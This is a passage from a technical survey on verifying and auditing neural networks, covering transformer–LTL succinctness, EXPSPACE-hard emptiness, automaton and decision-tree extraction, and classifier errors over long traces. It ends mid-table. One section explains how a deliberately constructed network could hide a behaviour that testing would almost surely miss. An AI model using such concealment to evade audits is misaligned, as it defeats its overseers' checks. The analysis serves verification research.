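Any LTL formula has an equivalent UHAT that is at most polynomially larger. The construction reserves one number in each vector for each part of the formula and sets it to 1 at the steps where that part is true. Attention layers handle the temporal operators. For example, `¬close S approve` means that an approval occurred and the case has not been closed since. An attention layer retrieves the most recent earlier step with a closing or an approval, and the formula is true if that step has an approval. For "until", the layer retrieves the nearest later step instead. Because LTL here includes both past and future operators, a rule has a UHAT at most polynomially larger than the shorter of its LTLf and pure-past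 versions.

In the opposite direction, any UHAT has an equivalent LTL formula that is at most exponentially larger. An attention layer copies an existing vector from another step and combines it with the current one, so the numbers in the vectors need at most polynomially many bits, and each layer has at most exponentially many possible vectors. For each possible vector, the translation builds a formula that is true wherever the layer produces that vector. For example, if attention selects the most recent of the highest-scoring steps, the formula is true when some earlier step has the required vector, every step since then has a lower score, and no step before it has a higher one. Earlier translations could produce doubly exponential formulas.

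Combined with the usual translation from LTL, this gives an NFA of at most doubly exponential size. Making it deterministic can add another exponential.

UHATs can define exactly the same trace sets as LTL. LTL cannot express whether a count is even, so no UHAT of any size can check whether the number of refunds is even. Recurrent networks can do this because they can recognise every trace set that a finite automaton can. They are therefore more expressive than UHATs, although they can be much less succinct.

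### The cost of finding out what a network accepts

An auditor might ask whether there is any history after which an agent would send money to an unverified account. If the network accepts a history when the agent would then send the money, the auditor is asking whether the network accepts any input, which is called the emptiness problem. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) explains that most verification questions contain this problem. For instance, to verify that a network accepts only inputs in which every key is followed by a value, we check whether it accepts any input that breaks this rule.

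For UHATs, the emptiness problem is EXPSPACE-complete. It is this hard because a row of the grid, with 2ⁿ cells, can hold a computer's memory, and the rules for neighbouring cells can require each row to follow from the one above according to the computer's program. The network then accepts some input exactly if the program finishes successfully. A fast method for emptiness would therefore give a fast method for every problem solvable in exponential memory. Emptiness is no harder than these problems, because an algorithm can translate the network into an exponentially long LTL formula and test its satisfiability using memory polynomial in the formula's length.

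Deciding whether two UHATs accept the same inputs is also EXPSPACE-complete, since testing emptiness means comparing a network with one that accepts nothing. EXPSPACE is provably larger than P, so neither problem has a polynomial-time algorithm. Both problems take polynomial time for DFAs. Verification is NP-complete for the ReLU networks that steer aircraft, but those networks take a fixed number of inputs rather than a trace of any length.

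Testing can fully determine the behaviour of a small automaton, but it is impractical for some UHATs. According to *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (Chen, Ma and Li, 2025), if two different DFAs have at most n states each, some trace of at most 2n − 2 steps distinguishes them. An auditor who knew that a system behaved like a three-state automaton, such as the one for the refund rule, could therefore determine its behaviour from traces of up to four steps. With two propositions, there are only 341 such traces, including the empty one. For UHATs, any such bound must be at least doubly exponential, and the network for n = 5 would pass every test shorter than 962 billion symbols.

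A deployed language model reads only inputs up to some maximum length, so the longest of these hidden behaviours could never occur. With a limit of one million symbols, the grid for n = 4 doesn't fit, but the grid for n = 2 needs only 256 symbols. There are five possible symbols (two for the column numbers, two for the cell contents and one for the marker), which gives about 10¹⁷⁹ inputs of that length. The network accepts exactly one of them, so random testing would almost certainly miss it.

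Limiting the input length doesn't make the problem easy in general either. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange study networks with a different form of hard attention and detailed information about each step's position. Deciding whether such a network accepts some input of length at most L is NP-complete if running time is measured relative to L itself, and NEXPTIME-complete if it is measured relative to the number of digits in L. NEXPTIME, the exponential-time counterpart of NP, contains the problems whose "yes" answers come with evidence that an algorithm can check in exponential time. It lies between PSPACE and EXPSPACE.

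For some networks, every equivalent LTL formula is exponentially longer than the network itself, so an auditor who translates the network into a formula may misread the result. People already misread formulas with seven operators.

### Small changes to the model

The difficulty depends on seemingly minor details of the attention mechanism. If a UHAT can attend only to earlier steps and always picks the earliest of the highest-scoring ones, the complexity of checking emptiness falls to NEXPTIME. Such a network can find the earliest approval but not the most recent one, so it can't compare a row with the row just above it.

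Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange find a similar limit for networks that have fixed precision, use no masks, and receive position information that repeats at regular intervals. If such a network accepts any input, it accepts one of at most exponential length, because an algorithm can cut unnecessary stretches out of a longer one. The proof also covers softmax attention.

With unlimited precision, the problem becomes undecidable, meaning no algorithm answers it correctly for every network. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) proves this for softmax transformers with only two attention layers, no masks and no position information. These networks can't see the order of the steps, but they can compute polynomials from how often each symbol occurs, so they can check whether the counts solve an equation such as x² + y² = z². Yuri Matiyasevich proved in 1970 that no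 algorithm can decide for every such equation whether it has a solution in whole numbers, so no algorithm can decide for every such network whether it accepts any input at all.

| Transformer | Precision | Does it accept any input? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| UHAT with masks | fixed | EXPSPACE-complete | Bergsträßer and colleagues |
| UHAT, earlier steps only, first of the best | fixed | in NEXPTIME | Bergsträßer and colleagues |
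| Softmax or hard attention, no masks, repeating position information | fixed | in NEXPTIME | *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* |
| The same with any position information | fixed | decidable, NEXPTIME-hard | *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* |
| Hard attention that averages over ties, detailed position information | grows with the logarithm of the input length | undecidable | *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* |
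| Softmax, two layers, no masks or position information | unlimited | undecidable | *The Counting Power of Transformers* |

Computers use fixed precision, so the undecidability results don't apply literally to any deployed network. But *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers* (Li and Cotterell, 2026) notes that rounding at fixed precision makes the result of a long sum depend on the order of its terms. A proof about a network therefore has to specify that order, and hardware that adds in a different order might, strictly speaking, run a different network.

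### Softmax transformers with fixed precision

The grid requires attention to select exactly one step, but softmax always gives some attention to other steps. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) point out in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* that earlier conversions from hard attention to softmax needed unrealistically large weights or very precise numbers. Their construction avoids this by letting the network grow with the logarithm of the input length. It simulates a Turing machine by writing out intermediate steps, as language models do when they reason in text, whereas a UHAT has to answer after a single pass over the input.

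Li and Cotterell (2025), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, study transformers that answer in a single pass, with fixed-precision softmax attention over earlier steps only and no position information. These transformers can define exactly the same trace sets as LTL with a single temporal operator, "at some earlier step", so they can't express "since" or "yesterday".

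Even this one operator takes care to encode. If a thousand earlier steps contain an approval, softmax attention gives each of them a weight of about 1/1,000. With few bits, these weights round to zero, and the layer misses all the approvals. Li and Cotterell solve this by adding a second layer that attends only to approvals at which the first layer had already detected an earlier one. There are never too many of these, because the first layer stops detecting approvals once their number passes its limit. An approval has occurred if either layer detects one.

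Equivalently, these transformers can recognise a trace set if and only if its smallest DFA never returns to a state after leaving it. The automaton for "no refund before approval" meets this condition, since it moves from *waiting* to *cleared* or *breach* and stays there. The automaton for the stricter rule of one approval per refund can return from *cleared* to *waiting*, so no transformer of this kind can check that rule on traces of every length.

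*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) extends this work to succinctness. Every fixed-precision softmax transformer has an equivalent formula in Li and Cotterell's logic that is at most exponentially longer. If the transformer accepts any input, it accepts one of at most exponential length, so its shortest accepted input cannot be doubly exponential in length, as it is in the grid.

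A formula can still need exponentially more levels of nesting than a layer needs bits of precision. Yang and colleagues show that a single layer with p bits of precision can recognise "at least 2ᵖ refunds", which is 1,024 refunds for p = 10. A formula that only looks back, as in Li and Cotterell's logic, needs at least 1,023 levels of nesting to express this, because a formula with fewer can't distinguish a trace of 1,023 refunds from one of 1,024. An LTL formula that can look both back and ahead needs only about half as many levels, but that number also grows exponentially with p.

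The rule in this example has a short, readable description, `#refund ≥ 1024`, in a language that can count and write numbers in binary. Yang and colleagues define such a language, which can express everything that these transformers can. They leave open whether every such transformer has a description in this language that is only polynomially larger than the transformer itself. If so, much of the exponential gap would come from LTL's inefficient way of counting.

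All of these results require rounding inside the attention calculation. Yang and colleagues prove that if only the rest of the network rounds its values, emptiness is undecidable even with two layers. According to *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026), UHATs can't determine whether a count is even, but softmax transformers can if their position information grows fast enough with the length of the input. An auditor applying one of these theorems to a particular system therefore has to check that system's attention, masks, position information and rounding. Bergsträßer and colleagues leave the exact succinctness of fixed-precision softmax transformers to later work.

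### Whether training finds such networks

The succinctness theorems establish that suitable weights exist, and the proofs give a procedure for constructing them, but neither shows that training on data would produce them. Bergsträßer and colleagues describe the evidence on whether training does this as mixed.

Li and Cotterell trained transformers on a range of formal languages and tested them on longer inputs. The networks were always right on the languages that the theory predicts they can handle, but made errors on the others, whatever the learning rate or random starting weights. *The Counting Power of Transformers* reports that training also works for some polynomial conditions, such as "the square of the number of a's is at least the number of b's". Huang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, also start from the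 observation that success on longer inputs depends on the task.

Yang and colleagues show that even complete data on short inputs may not determine a transformer's behaviour. If a learner knows the maximum size of the right fixed-precision softmax transformer and sees the correct answer for every input up to some length, that length must, in the worst case, be exponential in the transformer's size to leave only one possible behaviour. For example, a network that accepts nothing and one that accepts only traces with at least 1,024 refunds agree on all traces with fewer than 1,024 steps. They report that trained networks have generalised from length 50 to 150, or from 40 to 500, but get worse when inputs become long enough.

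Ordinary training therefore seems unlikely to produce the grid by accident, since the training data would have to contain inputs of the right form. But a person who wanted to hide a behaviour could construct the weights directly. The evidence about training is therefore less reassuring to an auditor who suspects the developer than to one who trusts the developer but worries about mistakes.

### Differences other than size

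A policy written as a conjunction consists of separate clauses, and an auditor can read, test or delete one of them without touching the others. A transformer can have such parts too, and the translation from LTL produces them by reserving one number for each part of the formula. But a transformer can provably behave the same way without them. If one layer multiplies its output vectors by an invertible matrix and the next layer reverses this, the network computes the same function, although each number in between is now a mixture of many truth values. Whether a trained network has separable parts is an empirical question. Researchers who examine trained networks often find single units that respond to several unrelated things, but nobody has proved that training must lead to this.

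Symbolic descriptions also allow local changes. An engineer can require one approval per refund by redirecting one arrow in the refund rule's automaton, and the verdict can change only for traces that use this arrow. A transformer applies the same weights at every step of every trace, so changing one weight can affect the verdict on any trace.

Checking whether an edit changed a network's behaviour is provably hard for UHATs, even if the edit changes a single number. In Bergsträßer and colleagues' construction, the final weighted sum has only one non-zero weight. Setting this weight to 0 produces a network that accepts nothing, so the edit changes the network's behaviour exactly if the original accepted some input. Deciding whether it did is the emptiness problem again. These proofs don't predict how large an edit's side effects are in a trained language model, which has to be determined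 by observation.

Two auditors who minimise their DFAs can compare the results state by state, because the smallest DFA for a trace set is unique. UHATs have no standard form that can be computed in polynomial time, because computing it would also decide equivalence in polynomial time, which is impossible. LTL formulas have no known efficient standard form either. Infinitely many sets of UHAT weights can produce the same behaviour. For example, doubling all the scores in an attention layer changes the weights but not which step has the highest score. An auditor who has approved one version of a model therefore can't tell by comparing weights alone whether a retrained version behaves differently.

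## Can a trained network be turned back into something short enough to audit?

Some small networks can be turned into a form short enough to audit. For example, a program can turn a classifier of tiny black-and-white images into a diagram that gives the same answer for every possible image. The lower bounds for transformers rule out short exact translations in general, but a trained network may behave much more simply than the worst case. Where exact translation fails, a program can still produce a surrogate, a simpler automaton, tree or formula that imitates the network, but an auditor then has to know how far the two can differ. These methods have not solved the problem for large controllers. In their 2026 survey, Manganaris and colleagues still count poor interpretability among the main weaknesses of learned robot policies.

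### Exact translation into a decision diagram

Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, translate networks whose inputs are all 0 or 1. Each unit outputs 1 if its weighted sum reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise, so it computes a logical function. One of their examples is a unit that outputs 1 when

`1.15·A + 0.95·B − 1.05·C ≥ 0.52`

This means "A or B if C is 0, and both A and B if C is 1". A unit with the rule `A + B − C ≥ 1` has different weights but computes the same function, so both units have the same translation.

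The translation first turns each unit into an ordered binary decision diagram (OBDD), a flow chart that tests the inputs one at a time in a fixed order and ends at 0 or 1. Different paths can lead to the same node if the remaining tests would give the same results. For a unit with n inputs, the diagram can need about 2^(n/2) nodes. If the weights are whole numbers, however, its size is at most proportional to n·W, where W is the sum of the absolute values of the weights and the threshold. This bound holds because only the running total matters after each test, and there are few possible totals.

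Weights rounded to a fixed number of digits can be rescaled to whole numbers, but each extra digit makes W about ten times larger. Shi and colleagues tested this with single units that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s using 256 pixels. One digit of precision gave about 97.8% accuracy and two digits gave 98.6%. With five digits, the program ran out of memory in all ten runs.

The program translates a whole network by combining the units' diagrams according to the network's wiring. It uses sentential decision diagrams (SDDs), which can branch on a whole formula instead of a single input. *SDDs are Exponentially More Succinct than OBDDs* (2016) proves that some functions have small SDDs but only exponentially large OBDDs. Programs can still answer the same key questions quickly using SDDs. Combining two SDDs takes time proportional to the product of their sizes, so the diagram can still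 grow exponentially over a long series of combinations, as the product of many automata can.

The networks in the case study distinguish between two digits in 16 by 16 pixel images. The first layer reduces the image to a 7 by 7 grid, the second reduces that grid to 3 by 3, and a final unit gives the answer.

| Network | Test accuracy | Nodes in the SDD | Pixel changes needed to reverse the answer, average over all possible images | Most changes needed for any image |
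|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 98.74% | 5,900 | – | – |
| 1 or 2, first network | 98.18% | 1,298 | 11.77 | 27 |
| 1 or 2, second network | 96.93% | 203 | 3.62 | 13 |

The two networks for 1 and 2 have the same architecture and differ only in their random starting weights. Their test accuracy is similar, but the second is much easier to fool, although its diagram is the shortest of the three. The averages cover all 2²⁵⁶ possible images, which no test could cover, but most of those images look like noise. For the images in the test set, the averages are only 4.47 and 2.61 pixels.

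The diagram for 0 and 1 also showed what the network relies on. For one image of a 0, the network answers "0" as long as three particular pixels stay white, whatever the other 253 are. Shi and colleagues filled in the other pixels to look like a 1, and the network still answered "0".

Because the diagram is exact, anything proved about it also holds for the network it describes. But an auditor has to check which version of the network that is. Shi and colleagues trained their networks with smooth activation functions, then replaced these with thresholds before translating the networks into diagrams. The diagrams describe the threshold versions, so a company that deployed the original would need a separate argument that the proofs hold for that version.

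### Readable forms and searchable forms

No auditor will read a diagram with 5,900 nodes from start to finish. Darwiche and Marquis (2002), in *A Knowledge Compilation Map*, separate languages that people can read and write with some ease from languages that only need to let a program answer questions quickly. They compare more than a dozen forms of propositional logic by size and by the questions a program can answer in polynomial time. This selection runs from the most compact form to the least:

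| Form | Does any input give "yes"? | Do all inputs give "yes"? | How many inputs give "yes"? | Do two descriptions always agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any circuit of "and", "or" and "not" | hard | hard | hard | hard |
| Circuit in which parts joined by "and" share no inputs | fast | hard | hard | hard |
| The same, and options joined by "or" exclude each other | fast | fast | fast | unknown |
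| OBDD | fast | fast | fast | fast |
| List of all inputs that give "yes" | fast | fast | fast | fast |

"Hard" means that no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP, and parts of the size ranking also depend on standard unproven assumptions. Each restriction on the circuit makes some calculation easier. If parts joined by "and" share no inputs, a program can count their solutions separately and multiply the counts. If options joined by "or" exclude each other, it can add the counts. In the example with A, B and C, the unit outputs 1 for three combinations of A and B when C is 0 and for one when C is 1, which makes four of its eight possible inputs.

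An auditor could translate both the network and a rule into OBDDs, then check whether every input that the network accepts satisfies the rule. This check is fast if both diagrams test the inputs in the same order, but hard if the orders differ. An auditor with several rules does best to check them one at a time, because none of the forms that Darwiche and Marquis consider suitable for this kind of work lets a program join any number of formulas with "and" in polynomial time, unless P = NP.

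These diagrams describe decisions about a fixed number of bits, but a rule about the order of events has to work for traces of different lengths.

### Learning an automaton from a recurrent network

*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) recovers DFAs from networks that read sequences, using L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* learns a DFA through queries about whether a given trace is accepted and whether a proposed automaton is correct. If the automaton is wrong, L* must be given a counterexample, which is a trace that the automaton misclassifies.

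Suppose a network has learned "no refund before approval" and every step is either an approval or a refund. L* queries the network, which accepts the empty trace and a single approval but rejects a single refund, even if an approval follows. L* therefore proposes a two-state automaton that forbids all refunds. The trace "approval, refund" is a counterexample, because the network accepts it. The automaton must therefore be in different states at the start and after an approval, since a refund is forbidden at the start but allowed after an approval. The next automaton L* proposes has three states, *waiting*, *cleared* and *breach*.

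The program answers the first kind of question by running the network. The second kind is much harder. Weiss and colleagues divide the possible contents of the recurrent network's memory into regions and treat each region as a state of another automaton. When this automaton and L*'s proposal give different results for a trace, the program runs the network on that trace. If L*'s proposal was wrong, L* receives the trace as a counterexample. Otherwise, the program divides a region further. The process ends when the two automata match or time runs out.

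This works well for networks that have learned simple rules. For seven standard test languages, whose DFAs have at most five states, the program recovered the correct automaton in under two seconds each. Weiss and colleagues also trained 54 networks on small random languages and recovered the exact language from 36 of them. When the target automata had ten states and three symbols, most of the reported extracted automata had 10 or 11 states, although one had 155. On average, these automata agreed with their networks on at least 99.8% of random test sequences, even at a length of 1,000. An older method, which divided each number's range into equal intervals, often produced more than 60,000 states for the same networks.

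Weiss and colleagues were less successful with a network trained to recognise simple email addresses. It made no errors on 40,000 training and 2,000 test examples, but within seconds the search found that it also accepted "25.net" and "5x.nem", which aren't email addresses. The search couldn't find a useful automaton in 400 seconds. After 178 seconds it proposed one with 134 states, which was hardly better than guessing on the training examples.

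The counterexamples are facts about the network, because the program obtained them by running the network. The states are also informative, since L* adds one only when some concrete input requires it. But the automaton as a whole remains a hypothesis, because both automata may differ from the network even when they agree with each other. In one experiment, the program stopped at a two-state automaton that matched its network poorly.

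Random tests can put an upper bound on how often such differences occur. If the automaton and the network agree on 1,000 random traces, an auditor can be 95% confident that they disagree on fewer than about 0.3% of traces from the same source. This doesn't rule out a refund that the network issues only after a rare sequence of events.

L* can also be applied to a transformer, since it only needs the transformer's answers about traces. But a transformer has no fixed-size memory to divide into regions, so Weiss and colleagues' method of finding counterexamples doesn't transfer directly. Even if the transformer behaved like a ten-state automaton with three kinds of step, the 2n − 2 bound for DFAs would mean testing every trace of up to 18 steps, about 581 million in all. Those tests couldn't establish that the transformer does behave like a ten-state automaton.

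### Decision trees from controllers

For a controller that reads a few numbers and chooses an action, the surrogate can be a decision tree. Each node tests a condition, such as whether the ball is to the left of the paddle, and each leaf gives an action. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, describe VIPER, which trains such a tree as follows:

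1. Run the network and record the situations that occur. In later rounds, run the latest tree instead.
2. Ask the network which action it would take in each situation.
3. Add the answers to those from earlier rounds, then draw a sample that favours situations in which a wrong action would be costly.
4. Train a new tree on the sample. After the last round, keep the tree that performs best.

Running the tree matters because its mistakes can lead to situations the network would never have entered. VIPER estimates how much reward a mistake could lose by comparing the network's predicted reward for its own choice with that for the worst action.

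Without these weights, a high rate of agreement could be misleading. Bastani and colleagues construct a task with two simple policies. One disagrees with the original controller on a smaller share of steps as the task gets longer, but misses the entire reward. The other disagrees much more often but loses less than one point.

VIPER's trees had fewer than 1,000 nodes and achieved perfect scores in the video game Pong, a simplified version of Pong, and cart-pole, in which a moving cart has to keep a pole upright. The trees for Pong received the positions of objects instead of pixels and were about a tenth the size of trees from DAGGER, an earlier method that ignores how serious each mistake is. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best possible balance of size and performance.

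Bastani and colleagues then tried to prove that the tree for simplified Pong never loses. The ball has a minimum vertical speed, so they only had to show that any ball starting in the upper half of the screen returns there within 40 steps. Although the tree had a perfect score, the solver found a starting position from which it loses. They fixed this by making the paddle slightly longer, so the proof covers the game with the longer paddle. An auditor of a real machine may not be able to change the equipment so easily.

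The proof is also about the tree, so it applies to the deployed controller only if the developer replaces the network with the tree.

A tree that a solver can check easily may still be too large for a person to understand. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone can list the conditions behind a single action in a VIPER tree, but people can't work through a deep tree's calculations themselves. One decision in a balanced tree with 1,000 nodes takes about ten tests, but to know when the controller turns left, an auditor would have to collect all the paths that end in "left".

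Some trees do get short enough to read. *dtControl* (Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2020) takes controllers that synthesis programs have already proved correct and stored as tables, and converts them into decision trees. One table, which controls two heaters in a ten-room building, lists 52,488 pairs of situations and permitted actions. A standard algorithm turned it into a tree with 8,648 decision nodes, while Ashok and colleagues' method produced a tree with three.

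This reduction occurs mainly because the table often permits several safe actions. At each stage, the method chooses the permitted action that occurs most often in the relevant part of the table, so large groups of situations can share a leaf. It continues until every leaf is correct for all its situations. *dtControl 2.0* (2021) explains that the tree represents the controller exactly or keeps a safe subset of its choices, whereas decision trees in machine learning normally generalise from examples.

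The small tree showed that the building needs temperature sensors in only two of its ten rooms. For a car's cruise control, another small tree slowed the car when the vehicle in front was far away. This behaviour exposed a mistake in the system model on which the correctness proof relied.

A trained network usually leaves much less room for such simplification, because it selects one action in each situation. A tree that selects a different action, even an equally safe one, no longer describes the network. The tree could still replace the network if the developer accepts a different controller.

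### When a proof about a surrogate applies to the network

A proof about a surrogate applies to the network only if someone can bound the difference between them. Suppose a surrogate's steering command never exceeds 0.90 and differs from the network's by at most 0.05 for every permitted input. Then the network's command never exceeds 0.95. An average difference of 0.05 wouldn't be enough, because the difference for a single input could be much larger.

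In a closed loop, small differences can also accumulate from step to step. Let ε be the largest deviation that the difference between the two controllers can cause in one step, and let L be the largest factor by which the surrogate's system can enlarge an existing deviation in one step. After T steps, the two runs differ by at most

`ε · (1 + L + L² + … + Lᵀ⁻¹)`

For ε = 0.01 and 50 steps, this is just under 0.1 if L is 0.9, but 11.6 if L is 1.1. A proof for the surrogate needs a safety margin at least this large, and the bound ε must hold in every situation the network's own runs can reach.

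To prove the bound ε, a program has to analyse the network's weights, which the surrogate was meant to avoid. The effort may still be worthwhile if one bound can support proofs of many properties. When the surrogate is an automaton or a tree with a few actions, even one disagreement with the network can matter. For example, even if an automaton never permits an early refund, the network might permit one on a trace where the two disagree.

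An auditor can check a violation found in the surrogate by replaying it on the original network. If the surrogate reaches a dangerous state from some starting position, the auditor runs the network from the same position. If the network also violates the specification, the finding holds however poorly the surrogate approximates the network. If the replay runs in a simulator, the result still depends on the simulator's accuracy.

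### Searching for violations with Synthify

Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems*, use this asymmetry in a program called Synthify. For a self-driving controller with 750 hidden units, its surrogate is a single formula:

`steering = 0.207 · angle − 0.313 · distance − 0.272`

The angle is between the car's heading and the centre line, and the distance is from the centre line to the front of the car. Synthify finds such coefficients by changing them at random and favouring changes that bring the formula's output closer to the network's. It then runs the formula in place of the network and searches for violations using the robustness score from signal temporal logic. It replays each violation on the network. If the network behaves safely, Synthify uses the false alarm to adjust the formula.

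Synthify also splits a specification such as "the angle stays within 90° and the distance below 2 metres" into separate limits. For each search, it usually picks a limit at random, and otherwise picks the one that earlier runs came closest to breaking. This prevents it from finding the same easy violation repeatedly.

Shi, Yang and colleagues compared Synthify with PSY-TaLiRo, an established falsification tool, on eight control systems. They gave each tool 50 attempts per system and repeated the experiment ten times.

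| | PSY-TaLiRo | Synthify |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that found a violation | 54.5% | 100% |
| Violations found in 10 minutes | 42.2 | 330.2 |
| Separate limits for which it found a violation | 35.3% | 83.9% |

Synthify's success rate is 45.5 percentage points higher than PSY-TaLiRo's, or 83.5% higher in relative terms. PSY-TaLiRo found no violations in three of the systems. The surrogate improved Synthify's success rate as well as its speed. Without it, the rate fell to 51.7% for the same number of attempts.

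On a scale from 0 to 1, the formulas' outputs differed from the networks' by 0.19 on average, so they weren't close copies. The difference was 0.40 for an electronic oscillator, but none of the violations were false alarms. For a quadcopter it was only 0.10, and there were about six false alarms in 50 attempts. The paper suggests the formulas could also help developers understand the networks, but with differences this large, a developer would have to check any such explanation against the network.

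The comparison covers only systems with known violations, so it is little help in interpreting a search that finds none. The eight systems came from a collection of 15, and the paper left out the other seven because earlier experiments had found no violations in them.

### Proofs that use partial understanding

Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove statements about the network itself rather than about a surrogate. Mechanistic interpretability means working out from a network's weights what algorithm it uses. The team trained small transformers to find the largest of K numbers and proved lower bounds on their accuracy. They tried 102 proof strategies on transformers trained from 151 random starting points.

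The most direct way to prove the transformer's accuracy is to run it on every input. This gives the exact accuracy, but there are 16,777,216 possible inputs of four numbers from a list of 64, and each additional number multiplies this by 64. A shorter proof can use an explanation of how the transformer works, for instance that it pays most attention to the largest number and copies it to the output. The proof then has to show a limit on how much the smaller numbers can interfere, which it can do for many inputs at once.

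Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs generally gave weaker bounds and seemed to require more understanding of the transformer. Explanations closer to the transformer's actual workings led to tighter bounds. An incorrect explanation can't make a valid proof false. The proof has to allow for everything the explanation leaves out, so a poor explanation leads to a weak bound. An auditor can therefore check the proof without trusting the person who interpreted the network.

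The main obstacle was that small errors with no recognisable pattern accumulated. Suppose that 100 parts of a calculation each contribute an error of up to 0.01. If the signs are random, the errors will typically add up to about 0.1. A short proof that doesn't work out the signs has to allow for a total of 1, which may be enough to change the answer. A proof can avoid this by calculating each error individually, but that makes it longer.

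The task is also far simpler than anything a deployed language model does. In addition, an accuracy bound is weaker than a safety guarantee. If a proof established 95% accuracy for all lists of four numbers, the transformer could still be wrong on up to 838,860 of them. To prove that an agent never issues a refund before approval, an auditor would need a bound of 100%, or a separate check of every case the proof does not settle.

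## Which constraints have no short formal statement?

In LTLf, "never cause harm" is `G ¬harm`, which uses only two operators. Its automaton has two states, one fewer than the automaton for "no refund before approval". But applying the rule to a trace requires a definition of *harm*, which may be long, disputed or available only as a trained classifier.

### Counting the definitions

To compare such rules fairly, we have to add the definitions of the propositions to the length of the formula:

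`total length = formula + definitions of its propositions`

For rules about tool calls, the definitions can be very short. For rules about the meaning of a message, they can be far longer than any formula. The sizes in this table are illustrative:

| Proposition | Definition | Length |
|---|---|---|
| the agent issues a refund | compare the tool's name with a fixed text | one line |
| the website is untrusted | look for its address in a list of 5,000 | about 100 kilobytes |
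| the message harms the customer | run a classifier with 100 million parameters of 16 bits each | 200 megabytes |

An auditor can look up any entry in a list of addresses and ask why it is there, but can't do the same with a classifier's parameters. Using a learned classifier to define a proposition therefore adds another unreadable network to the specification.

A company could replace the classifier with a one-line question to a language model, such as "Does this message harm the customer?" The definition then looks short, but the answer also depends on the model's weights, so another model may answer differently.

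A learned proposition also limits what a proof can establish. The ACAS Xu proofs compared a network with ranges of distances and speeds, whose meaning didn't depend on any network. If a classifier defines harm, a proof can show at most that the agent never sends a message the classifier flags. People still have to judge examples to find out whether the classifier flags the right messages.

Consistency checks become less informative too. A solver normally treats *refund* and *harm* as unrelated facts, so it reports that some trace satisfies `F refund ∧ G ¬harm`. If the classifier flags every refund as harm, no real session can satisfy both parts. The solver can't detect this conflict without analysing the classifier.

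### Classifier errors over a long trace

Even a small error rate can matter a great deal when a rule applies to every step. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags each harmless step with probability ε, independently of the other steps. A single flag makes `G ¬harm` false, so a harmless session of n steps counts as a violation with probability

`1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ`

| Error rate per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
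|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

A classifier that is right about 99.9% of harmless steps raises a false alarm in 63% of harmless sessions with 1,000 steps. If ten of 10,000 sessions of this length contain harm, it flags about 6,300 harmless ones. Even if it catches all ten harmful sessions, fewer than one in 600 flagged sessions contains harm. To limit false alarms to 1% of harmless sessions, it could wrongly flag only about one harmless step in 100,000.

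Missed harm doesn't accumulate in the same way. If a session contains one harmful step and the classifier misses 5% of such steps, the chance of missing it is 5%, however long the session is.

Wrong flags make an "eventually" rule too lenient instead of too strict. Suppose `F warning` requires the agent to warn the customer at some point, and a classifier recognises warnings. One wrong "yes" from the classifier satisfies the rule. At an error rate of 0.1% per step, 63% of 1,000-step sessions without any warning would pass.

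Real errors are rarely independent. An unusual phrase may trigger a false alarm each time a customer uses it, which concentrates the errors in a few sessions. Without independence, the probability of at least one false alarm can lie anywhere between ε and n·ε, which is 0.1% to 100% for 1,000 steps and an error rate of 0.1%. An attacker can also search for harmful wording that the classifier misses, in which case an average over ordinary sessions does not predict how often the classifier will fail.

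### Specifying the whole system

Some components perform tasks that nobody knows how to define formally. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of a module in a self-driving car that distinguishes people from other objects. They consider it hard to specify such components formally, and perhaps impossible if the task resembles a Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation.

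Their solution is to specify the behaviour of the whole system instead. For example, the car must keep a minimum distance from every object while it is moving:

`G (moving → distance ≥ 2)`

Here *distance* is the number of metres to the nearest object. The formula has no terms for people, cameras or neural networks. If the recognition module confuses a pedestrian with a signpost, the car still complies as long as it stays two metres away from both.

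In a simulator, a program has the position of every object and can evaluate this formula exactly. On the road, the car has to measure the distance, so the specification also determines which sensors the car needs, as Seshia and colleagues point out. If the car estimates distances with a camera and a neural network, the specification again depends on a learned component. A laser rangefinder would avoid most of this problem, but someone would still have to decide whether a drifting plastic bag counts as an object.

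Seshia and colleagues believe that specifying the whole system is easier in many, if not most, cases. Monitoring an agent's tool calls follows the same idea, but it can't catch damage the agent does through words alone. If an agent persuades a customer to give up a valid claim, the outcome depends on the customer's beliefs, which are even harder to specify than the text.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that developers of powerful AI systems should have to provide quantitative safety guarantees. Their approach has three components:

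- A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world.
- A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, for the system relative to the world model.

The world model lets specifications cover outcomes, such as a patient's health, as well as the system's outputs. But it also adds to the total description, because the guarantee depends on every assumption in the model.

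Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications by how much safety they would provide if they worked. Level 0 is to have no specification, and level 1 relies on the intuitions of human judges. The other levels leave auditors with very different material to examine:

| Level | Specification | What an auditor has to examine |
|---|---|---|
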